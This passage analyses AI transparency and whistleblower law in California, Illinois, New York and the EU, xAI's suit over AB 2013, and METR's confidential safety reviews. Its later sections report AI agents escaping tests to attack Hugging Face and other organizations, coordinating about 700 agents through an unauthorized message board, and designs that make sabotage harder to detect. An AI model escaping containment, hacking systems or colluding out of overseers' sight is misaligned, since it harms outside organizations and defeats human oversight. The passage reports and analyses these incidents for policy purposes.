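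If danger were her only ground for reporting, the federal immunity would not clearly protect her against a trade-secret claim. She could argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation, but that argument seems untested.

### Who is left out

An earlier version of SB 53 protected more people. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described it in July as covering employees and contractors of large developers who reported risks or noncompliance. By September it covered only employees, and only those responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents.

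This leaves out many of the people most likely to notice a problem early. A freelance tester may be the first to get a model to explain how to make a pathogen. A data labeler at a supplier may see hundreds of alarming answers in a week. An engineer who maintains training software may discover that nobody has switched on the monitoring. A developer also has some control over who qualifies, because it decides what each job involves.

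There is a reasonable case for covering only safety staff. They can better tell a catastrophic risk from an ordinary fault than other employees can, and the attorney general's office may not have the expertise to sort through many weak reports. The law also gives covered employees unusually strong remedies, which the state may not want to extend to everyone.

Employees who are not covered keep their rights under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected violations, including violations of SB 53. They mainly lose the anonymous channel and the right to report a danger that breaks no law. Secrecy is a weaker reason to exclude them, because a report to the attorney general does not go to a competitor, and the state must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets before it passes a report to another agency.

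The exclusion of contractors is harder to defend. Section 1102.5 protects employees, so it does not help most freelancers. The federal immunity may cover what they reveal, but it does not bar the developer from refusing them further work.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025) notes many similarities between the two laws. When Hattingh examined the New York bill in September 2025, its main difference from SB 53 on redaction was that the state's attorney general and homeland security division could request the unredacted framework. He pointed out that the bill neither required them to request it nor specified what they could do with it. The governor signed the act that December, with changes that brought it closer to California's law.

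Contractors are better protected in New York than in California, regardless of what the RAISE Act provides. New York's general whistleblower statute, Section 740 of the Labor Law, covers former employees and many independent contractors. It protects reports to public bodies about substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

Illinois has gone further than California on outside checks. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor must read the redacted text to test a redaction, and so becomes another affiliate with a duty of confidence. It could still tell the public something useful, such as that it had found trade secrets in 11 of the 12 redacted passages it read. Hattingh,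 considering an earlier Illinois bill with a similar audit, doubted that a private auditor chosen by the developer, with many other things to check, would have the interest or expertise to decide disputed trade-secret claims.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would protect independent contractors and former employees as well as current staff. It does not cover redactions or audits. It is still a bill, and if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

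### AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

AB 2013, which California enacted in September 2024, requires less detail than SB 53 but applies to far more developers. It covers any generative AI system, free or paid, that Californians can use in a version released since January 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of the system's training data that addresses 12 topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which may be given as a range), any cleaning of the data, and whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information. Systems used only for security, for flying aircraft or for national defense are exempt.

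The law does not require developers to publish weights or system architecture, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) notes. It has no penalty of its own, so the attorney general would probably enforce it through California's unfair competition law.

OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without going to court. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary lists broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data, and gives a starting date of around 2018. xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) quotes xAI as calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". On 30 December, xAI posted its own limited disclosure and told the court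 that California might find it inadequate and demand more.

### Is forced disclosure a taking of property?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. xAI argues that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets and therefore property. In its example, most developers would collect court rulings from the courts' own websites, but one might find a less obvious source, and a rival that learned of it would collect the same data. xAI says that publication would end the secrecy that makes the information valuable, and that California offers no compensation.

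The leading case is Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data about its pesticides to sell them, and it objected when the agency planned to use and publish the data. The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets are property, then considered what the company could reasonably have expected when it handed over each set of data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What federal pesticide law provided | Result |
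|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing about secrecy | No taking |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | A promise to keep trade secrets confidential | A taking if the EPA broke the promise, so Monsanto could claim compensation |
| After September 1978 | Notice that the EPA could use and disclose the data | No taking |

The test comes from an earlier case, Penn Central. A court weighs the economic harm to the owner, how much the rule upsets the expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. In Monsanto, the owner's expectations decided the outcome.

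xAI says that it began investing in early 2023, when federal and state law protected its secrets and nobody had yet introduced AB 2013. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, answers that California has long required companies to disclose facts about products such as cleaning fluids, cookware and pesticides. In his view, an AI company in 2023 should have expected regulation of some kind. This is persuasive for new models. It is less so for models released before the law existed, because their developers can no longer avoid the duty by staying out of California.

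xAI also makes a bolder claim, that publication is automatically a taking because it destroys the owner's right to exclude others. If a court agreed, it would not weigh the public's interest at all. Hattingh knows of no trade-secret case in which this argument has succeeded.

In Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought disclosure completely destroyed the companies' property, while the other applied the Penn Central test. The court ruled this way even though Massachusetts had never promised secrecy, so the decision is more favorable to developers than Monsanto is. It does not bind courts in California.

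### The free-speech argument

The First Amendment also protects a speaker's choice not to speak. xAI argues that AB 2013 compels it to publish specific content, and that courts should apply strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. It adds that a list of datasets would mainly benefit competitors, because consumers have little use for one and learn more from test results. It also views the law as an attempt to influence what its models write, because the law's supporters had complained of biased data.

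California replies that the summaries are factual product information, which states may require more freely. They help people compare systems and work out where biases or limitations might come from. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, compares the summary to an ingredient label and notes that the law does not require source code or proprietary algorithms. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also supports the state and argues for a relaxed standard of review.

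### The rulings so far

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's case against it continues. He accepted that xAI had the right to sue, partly because California would not rule out enforcing the law against the company. But he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its claims.

The property claim failed because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. A company suing to protect a secret is understandably reluctant to describe it, but it can ask to file the details under seal.

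Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a product. He therefore applied an intermediate test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. Someone with a medical question, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. He still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free-speech claim, because evidence might show that the summaries are of little use or that the state requires too much disclosure.

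xAI had also complained that it could not tell whether a high-level summary meant 100 words or 100 pages. The judge thought the list of 12 topics was probably clear enough.

xAI appealed, and the federal appeals court for California heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The original lawsuit is on hold and developers must still comply with AB 2013. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, but the court's reasoning could affect other transparency laws.

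### What this would mean for a law on architecture

A law requiring developers to publish architecture would be easier to challenge than AB 2013. Bernal could reject xAI's property claim because a general summary might reveal no secret. A developer ordered to publish its layer count or learning rate could point to an exact number that it had protected and competitors did not know. It would have no such claim over facts that outsiders can cheaply work out, such as the width of OpenAI's retired model ada once the method of measuring it was public.

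The outcome would probably depend on how much the law required developers to publish. A state might require only the number of layers each token passes through, counting repeats, or it might require the full training recipe.

| | Layer count | Full training recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | Probably modest, since researchers have published several looped designs | Severe, since a rival could skip years of experiments |
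| Public interest | Helps outsiders judge how much a model can work out without writing it down | Would let outsiders check more, but also help people build dangerous systems |
| Free speech | A single fact, though the state would have to rely on safety, because few customers choose a chatbot by its layers | Probably more than necessary, because a regulator could review the recipe in confidence |

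Under Monsanto, a developer that trains a model after either law has passed has little reason to expect secrecy. But new models often reuse older methods, and a company could argue that it developed those methods when no law required disclosure. SB 53 might strengthen that argument. Hattingh warned that if states always let companies redact trade secrets, even when lives are at stake, companies may develop a reasonable expectation that this will continue.

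A state could also offer to pay companies for the trade secrets it makes them disclose. Musser notes that the Supreme Court approved a system in which pesticide companies first had to go to arbitration over the value of their data, and suggests that a similar procedure would make a court less likely to strike down a whole disclosure law. A state might be able to afford compensation for a model's layer count, but the amount owed for a frontier training recipe could be enormous.

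Requiring developers to give the information to a regulator rather than the public carries less legal risk. The information stays secret, so a takings claim would be much weaker. But if the state promises confidentiality and later decides the public needs to know, it will be in the same position as the EPA after it broke its promise to Monsanto. Musser therefore advises lawmakers who may want to publish such information later not to promise secrecy when they collect it.

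## The EU AI Act: architecture shown to regulators but not to the public

A developer can comply with California's laws without telling anyone how it designed its model. The European Union's AI Act requires the developer to document the design and show it to regulators who ask and to some business customers. The public gets only a summary of the training data. Regulators must keep what they learn confidential, but EU law sometimes lets a worker take a trade secret to the press.

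The Act covers any company (a "provider") that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so it reaches the big American developers. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises these models.

### What providers must write down

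Article 53 of the Act gives a provider four duties:

- to draw up technical documentation of the model and supply it to the AI Office or a national authority on request;
- to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

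Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation, and Annex XII does the same for the information given to other companies. Both include the architecture and the number of parameters, which OpenAI has left out of its public reports since GPT-4. *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that Annex XI also covers the computing resources used for training, the training time and the model's energy consumption.

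| Information | Companies that build on the model | National authorities | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes, subject to trade secrets | On request | On request | No |
| Permitted uses, licence, and size of inputs and outputs | Yes | On request | On request | Not required |
| Sources of training data and how the provider selected and cleaned it | Yes, subject to trade secrets | On request | On request | A general summary |
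| Training methods and the reasons for the main design choices | Not required | On request | On request | No |
| Computing power, training time and energy | Not required | On request | On request | No |
| Source code and weights | Not required | Not part of the documentation | Through a formal evaluation | No |

A hospital software company that builds a note-taking tool on someone else's model therefore seems entitled to know how many parameters the model has. But the provider's duty to inform such companies is subject to trade-secret protection. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, read this as limiting disclosure to what the company receiving the information strictly needs to comply with the Act. A software company rarely needs a layer count for that. A provider that shares its architecture would be wise to have each customer sign an NDA.

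Most providers handle these duties through the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that independent experts drafted at the Commission's request and published in 2025. It combines the two annexes into a single *Model Documentation Form* that marks who should receive each item. Business customers get their items without asking. The AI Office has to request its items, state a legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary. A national authority makes its request through the AI Office. A provider that has not signed the Code must show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

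The AI Office therefore does not automatically hold a file on every model. This is good for security, because a central store of frontier designs would attract spies. But a regulator that doesn't know a design is unusual has little reason to ask about it. Outsiders first heard from an anonymous source in the press that Astra, OpenAI's hard-to-monitor model, might use recurrent depth.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The exemption does not apply to the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm,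 report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The public summary covers training data but not design. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, says the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed. Margoni and King think the Commission's template for the summary gives providers too much discretion, because they can describe their data in general prose without identifying many individual datasets. In their view, most training data doesn't qualify as a trade secret anyway, because it comes from public sources that anyone in the field could use. The method of choosing those sources is more likely to qualify, and the template doesn't require providers to disclose it.

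### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 91, the Commission can request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if that information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access through an API or by other technical means, "including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

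The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August 2026. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, access may extend to:

- the source code and the weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the model's internal state while it runs, which evaluators may inspect and change;
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

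With this access, the Commission could settle the dispute over Astra's design. Its experts could read the code and count how many layers each token passes through in Astra and in GPT-5.6 Sol. They could also stop Astra partway through an answer and examine the numbers it passes from one loop to the next, though researchers cannot yet reliably interpret those numbers.

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, objected to an earlier draft of these rules, calling the access it allowed "unlimited and thereby clearly disproportionate". It wanted the Commission to use an API wherever possible and to treat any access to a model as a last resort. The final text requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, but it keeps the reference to employee-level access.

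CCIA Europe also objected to a power to make providers switch off the logs that record what the Commission does with a model. The Commission has a good reason to want this power, because a company that could read the test questions would learn what its regulator suspected and might train the model to pass. But companies also use logs to catch thieves, and without them a spy using an evaluator's account would be much harder to notice. The final rule allows the Commission to require providers to switch off logging only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. CCIA Europe had proposed a controlled test environment that keeps its logs, which seems better if the company's own staff can't read them until the evaluation is over.

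Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, giving incomplete or misleading information, or failing to provide access. In California, the maximum is $1 million for each violation of SB 53.

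The documentation duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its powers to evaluate models and impose fines began. Providers of models on the market before August 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

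### Can a provider refuse by citing trade secrets?

A provider cannot refuse to give the Commission information just because it is a trade secret. Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, which expressly include source code. As Margoni and King explain, this restricts what the authorities may pass on and does not cancel the provider's duty to disclose. The Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), supports their reading, because one of its recitals says it does not affect rules that require companies to disclose trade secrets to the public or to public authorities.

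A provider can still dispute how much the Commission asks for. CCIA Europe points out that Article 78 limits requests to strictly necessary data. The provider could argue, for example, that the Commission does not need the weights to check a statement about training time. It could also challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, but would risk a fine if it withheld access and then lost.

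Independent experts appointed by the Commission also have confidentiality duties. They must commit to protecting what they see, maintain security protocols and declare their interests. They have the same duty of professional secrecy as EU officials, which continues after their work ends. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider or another provider in at least the previous 12 months.

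CCIA Europe worried that one expert might evaluate several competing companies' models. The final rules do not forbid this. An expert who has examined one company's training code will still remember it when examining a competitor's, just as an engineer does after changing jobs. But few people have the skills to evaluate a frontier model, and an expert who has seen several can better tell whether one is unusual. The AI Office's loss of expertise from a ban would probably outweigh the gain in secrecy.

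If the Commission opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can make a company justify its claims of secrecy document by document. The company may also have to supply a redacted version and describe each redacted item. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission can also decide to disclose information because it is not secret or because there is an "overriding interest" in disclosure. The company then has one week to object, and the Commission must give reasons if it goes ahead.

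California has no similar procedure for redactions under SB 53. But the EU procedure applies only to material the Commission obtains for formal proceedings, and its main purpose is to let an accused company see the evidence against it. Outside such proceedings, nobody has to check whether a model's layer count deserves protection.

### Trade secrets and whistleblowers

Two EU directives, which member states implement through national laws, protect people who reveal trade secrets. Under Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, a court must dismiss an owner's claim if the person disclosed the secret to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, and acted to protect the general public interest. The article does not list permitted recipients, so it can cover a disclosure to a journalist. It separately protects freedom of expression, including the freedom of the media. Article 78 of the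 AI Act includes these exceptions in the Act's own confidentiality rules.

Article 5 is a defense in a trade-secret lawsuit, but it does not stop an employer from dismissing someone. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, bans retaliation, including dismissal. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to reports of AI Act infringements.

The directive covers almost everyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, freelancers, shareholders, trainees and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also covers former workers and people who learned of the breach during recruitment. Data labelers and freelance testers, whom California's law on frontier models leaves out, are therefore protected in the EU. To qualify, a worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of EU law in one of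 the areas the directive covers. Breaches include acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without violating its wording.

She may report inside the company or go straight to an authority. Reports to EU bodies have the same protection as reports to national ones, so she can contact the AI Office. An authority must normally acknowledge her report within seven days and give her feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

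The directive's chapter on public disclosures allows her to go public in any of these situations:

- she reported to an authority, with or without reporting inside the company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time;
- she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible;
- she reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

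If she meets these conditions and reasonably believes that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, she is not liable for revealing a trade secret or breaking a duty of confidentiality. US federal immunity is much narrower.

| | US federal immunity | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Any individual | Almost anyone who learned of the breach through work |
| What she may report | A suspected violation of law | A breach of EU law in the areas covered, including the AI Act |
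| Whom she may tell | American officials and attorneys, in confidence | Her employer, national authorities and EU bodies |
| May she tell the press? | No | Yes, if she meets the conditions for going public |
| Claims it blocks | Trade-secret claims | Trade-secret, breach-of-secrecy and other claims |
| Protection from dismissal | None | Yes |

Suppose the OpenAI engineer whose new design makes sabotage harder to detect works in Dublin. Her test would support a report if the change meant OpenAI was failing in its duty to reduce systemic risks. She could send the AI Office her figures, and the layer count if needed to explain them. If nobody acted within three months, she could take the figures to a newspaper. She would be in a much weaker position if the AI Office had looked into her report and reasonably found no breach, because the directive requires appropriate action, which need not mean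 agreeing with her.

Her position is worse if she speaks only to an independent researcher. The Whistleblower Directive defines a public disclosure as making information available in the public domain, which a private message to one expert does not do. The expert is not an authority either, so the message might fall outside the directive even when a newspaper article would be covered. Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive could still protect her from a trade-secret claim, but probably not from losing her job.

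Both directives depend on European courts, so an engineer in San Francisco who told a European newspaper about a danger would have trouble relying on them if OpenAI sued her in California.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission had a serious case to consider as soon as its new powers began. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that officials said on 31 July that both companies had privately told the Commission before they told the public.

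On 9 October the commissioner for digital technology, Henna Virkkunen, convened the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the AI Office followed the panel's advice and sent Anthropic and OpenAI questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It also asked whether the attacks had affected organizations in the EU.

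The Commission had not opened formal proceedings, although the Italian headline describes this as the start of an investigation. On 4 December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though possibly not until January.

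The Commission can use most of its powers without opening proceedings. It can demand documents and evaluate a model. In an emergency, it can also order a provider to keep a model off the market if there is initial evidence of an infringement. CCIA Europe argues that this last power goes beyond what the AI Act allows, so a company that received such an order would probably challenge it.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

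The companies' best defense may be that the Act does not apply to research. Article 2 excludes models developed solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) quotes a recital under which the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used only for research, development and prototyping before release. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over an unreleased model in a test environment, whatever the model does there.

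According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. The official added that the Act does apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources describe a somewhat different argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

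The official's argument makes practical sense, since an attack does the same damage whether or not the attacking model is on sale, but the Act's text gives it less support. The exclusion ends when a provider places a model on the market, and a model that escapes has not been sold. Article 2 denies the exclusion to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. A court might hesitate to apply it to a test that was supposed to stay inside.

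The Commission would have a much easier case over any model that was already on sale when the incident happened. The provider's duties to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents would already apply to that model, and further testing would not suspend them. Each model's release date may therefore matter more than what the agents did. If the companies win the argument over unreleased models, the Commission could not supervise a developer's newest model when the developer knows least about what it will do. The Commission could use its power to see source code and weights only after release.

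### Who can judge the supervisor?

Confidential supervision prevents outsiders from telling whether the supervisor is doing its job. In early December 2026, the public did not have the full questions the Commission had sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, or the companies' replies. Much of what was known came from people who remained anonymous because the information was confidential.

This matters more because the Commission has a reason to be lenient. Bloomberg notes that formal investigations could increase tensions with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. If the Commission closed the case in January, outsiders could not tell whether the companies had given good answers, its lawyers doubted that the Act covered testing, or it wanted to avoid a trade dispute.

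The Commission faces some checks. Companies can ask the Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a fine, and the court has full power to review the amount. The scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. Anyone in the EU can request documents, although the Commission can withhold those whose release would harm a company's commercial interests. However, court review is more likely to expose excessive strictness than leniency, because a company will appeal an unfair fine, but a member of the public who thinks the Commission should have imposed one will usually have no standing to sue.

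Publishing everything would be a poor solution because providers would fight every request if competitors could see their answers, and some of the material would be dangerous to publish. Margoni and King propose a compromise for the training-data summaries, in which the provider has to prove that something is secret, and an authority decides and records its reasons so that a court can review them. They warn that without independent review the system could become "self-certified opacity".

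Their proposal would also work for architecture. The AI Office could examine Astra's code and publish only whether Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as OpenAI has stated. That would answer outsiders' question without revealing either model's layer count. The Commission could also report each year how many times it requested documents, source code or weights, how many claims of secrecy it rejected, and how many inquiries it closed without action. These figures would not help competitors, and they would give the public some basis for judging whether the Commission uses its access.

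## METR inside AI companies: safety reviews under confidentiality

METR is an American non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies since 2023, sometimes before release. Unlike the European Commission, which can order a developer to open its models to inspection, METR needs an invitation. Its researchers see information that the companies keep from nearly everyone else, and in exchange they accept limits on what they can publish.

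METR gets most of its funding from donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models. It also advises one of the developers' regulators, the EU's AI Office, under a small contract while holding the developers' secrets.

### How METR keeps a developer's secrets

METR (2026) described its confidentiality rules in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted within METR, and labels documents and chat channels with their level so that staff don't have to remember it. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can query it or read its answers. They refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and call its developer the "playful-panda lab" even among colleagues who know which company it is. For each evaluation, METR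 makes a separate copy of its analysis code that only that team can open.

New employees practise answering awkward questions in one-to-one training, because some slips are subtle. For example, the policy warns them against confirming that METR does not have access to something. Suppose a reporter asks an employee whether METR is testing unreleased models from each of four companies. If she says no for three and declines to comment on the fourth, he can infer that METR is testing the fourth company's models, so she has to decline to comment on all four. The policy also warns staff about betting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge.

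Under these rules, METR's staff may comment publicly on a developer only from public information. An employee can point out that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Outside official statements, she should not say that no lab has a model close to doing a certain task. Few people could say this with as much authority, but it would reveal something about every unreleased model she had seen. Outsiders therefore can't conclude much from the silence of METR's staff, just as they couldn't from the silence of OpenAI's former employees in 2024.

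METR's own security also matters, because stealing confidential information from an evaluator may be easier than stealing it from a developer. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. METR's most sensitive category covers information about architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. It treats the answers of unreleased models as less sensitive.

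In the first incident, someone stole a key to public models from a researcher's personal server and used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that would have alerted it to the theft. In the second, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models spent part of May probing METR's public systems. Around the same time, a bug in one of METR's websites could have exposed some output from non-public models. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the hackers had obtained anything. METR has since hired a security lead, but developers can still reasonably cite these incidents when they limit what an evaluator may take away.

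### The terms of four reviews

The terms of METR's reviews vary, even with the same company. The table covers four reviews. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, describes the access METR had for the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 but not the terms for redacting or approving that report.

| | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | OpenAI and Hugging Face (August 2026) |
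|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model, its reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | The best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and facts about their design and use | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, and talks with nine researchers |
| Time on site | None reported | None reported | Some weeks at Anthropic, for one METR researcher | Six days, over three visits |
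| Payment | None | None | None | None, but free API credits worth about $400,000 |
| Who could redact | OpenAI | Anthropic | Not in the progress report | OpenAI |
| Who approved the text | OpenAI's communications and legal staff | Anthropic, which could veto publication | Not in the progress report | OpenAI reviewed it for redactions and also commented on tone |
| What readers learned about redactions | None affected the conclusions or tone | One rephrasing, which no major conclusion depended on | Not in the progress report | The text marks some, and none of the others was important to the conclusions |

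METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for any of these assessments.

METR used the checklist to try to learn things about GPT-5 that it could not test. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. After publication, Sato, who works at METR, listed on a forum what METR had redacted: details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. He thought the review was reasonable for a document not meant as formal oversight.

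OpenAI kept similar terms for later models. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, they had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the text for confidential information and leave the conclusions alone. METR reported no changes to its conclusions or tone. But it also told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block METR from publishing any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

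For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies and a public one of more than 300 pages, according to its law firm, Neal & Leroy.

In that project, METR also showed how an evaluator can use architecture information without publishing it. Without disclosing any layer counts, it concluded, partly from what the companies told it about their designs, that none of their most capable models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. Outsiders wanted to know much the same thing about Astra in September, but METR's conclusion covered the models of early 2026, so it does not settle the argument about Astra. In November 2025, METR had similarly reported no changes to the architecture of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that were critical for risk.

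### Five redactions in Anthropic's report

California lets developers redact trade secrets from their safety documents, and no one routinely checks the redactions. But in its *Sabotage Risk Report*, which assesses whether Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own to help cause a catastrophe, Anthropic said it would show the redacted text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

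The public version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report leaves out five passages. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) considers how much Anthropic removed, whether its stated reasons were accurate, whether it balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the company. Anthropic labelled four of the passages as intellectual property, but one of these contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic removed the fifth for public safety, and METR thought the label should also have mentioned operational security.

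METR accepted all five redactions because publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much about the risk. However, METR thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. This explanation tells readers much more than they usually learn about a redaction, without revealing any secret.

METR judged only the redactions in the report. Anthropic also privately gave METR information that the report left out, and METR did not assess whether the company should have included it.

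One of METR's objections concerned how Anthropic had built Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued that the model was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, for the older model's good behaviour to be reassuring. After Anthropic privately described the changes in scale and training, METR replied that they might be too large to support this argument. Anthropic then reviewed METR's text under their mutual NDA, and METR reworded the objection to reveal less about the changes. Readers can see that a well-informed reviewer was less reassured than the company, but not how much bigger the new model is or how its training differed.

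Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. It had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people could at least have noticed a veto. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

The review exists in two versions because Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's first draft. In the second version, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommends the first version, which covers the report as METR originally received it. If METR had published only the second, readers would not have known what problems the outside review had found in the original report.

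### Six days at OpenAI

The review of the Hugging Face attack was harder, because METR was investigating an embarrassing incident while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. OpenAI (2026) announced the assessment on 29 July, the same day it agreed on terms with METR. That evening, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR went to OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Greenblatt, who later criticized Astra's reported design, was working as a contractor for METR.

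In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they had expected to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, for two days each time, after they wrote in their drafts that there were problems with the data.

OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the sample couldn't show how common the behaviour was. On their third visit, the reviewers received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used an unauthorized message board. These let them estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack.

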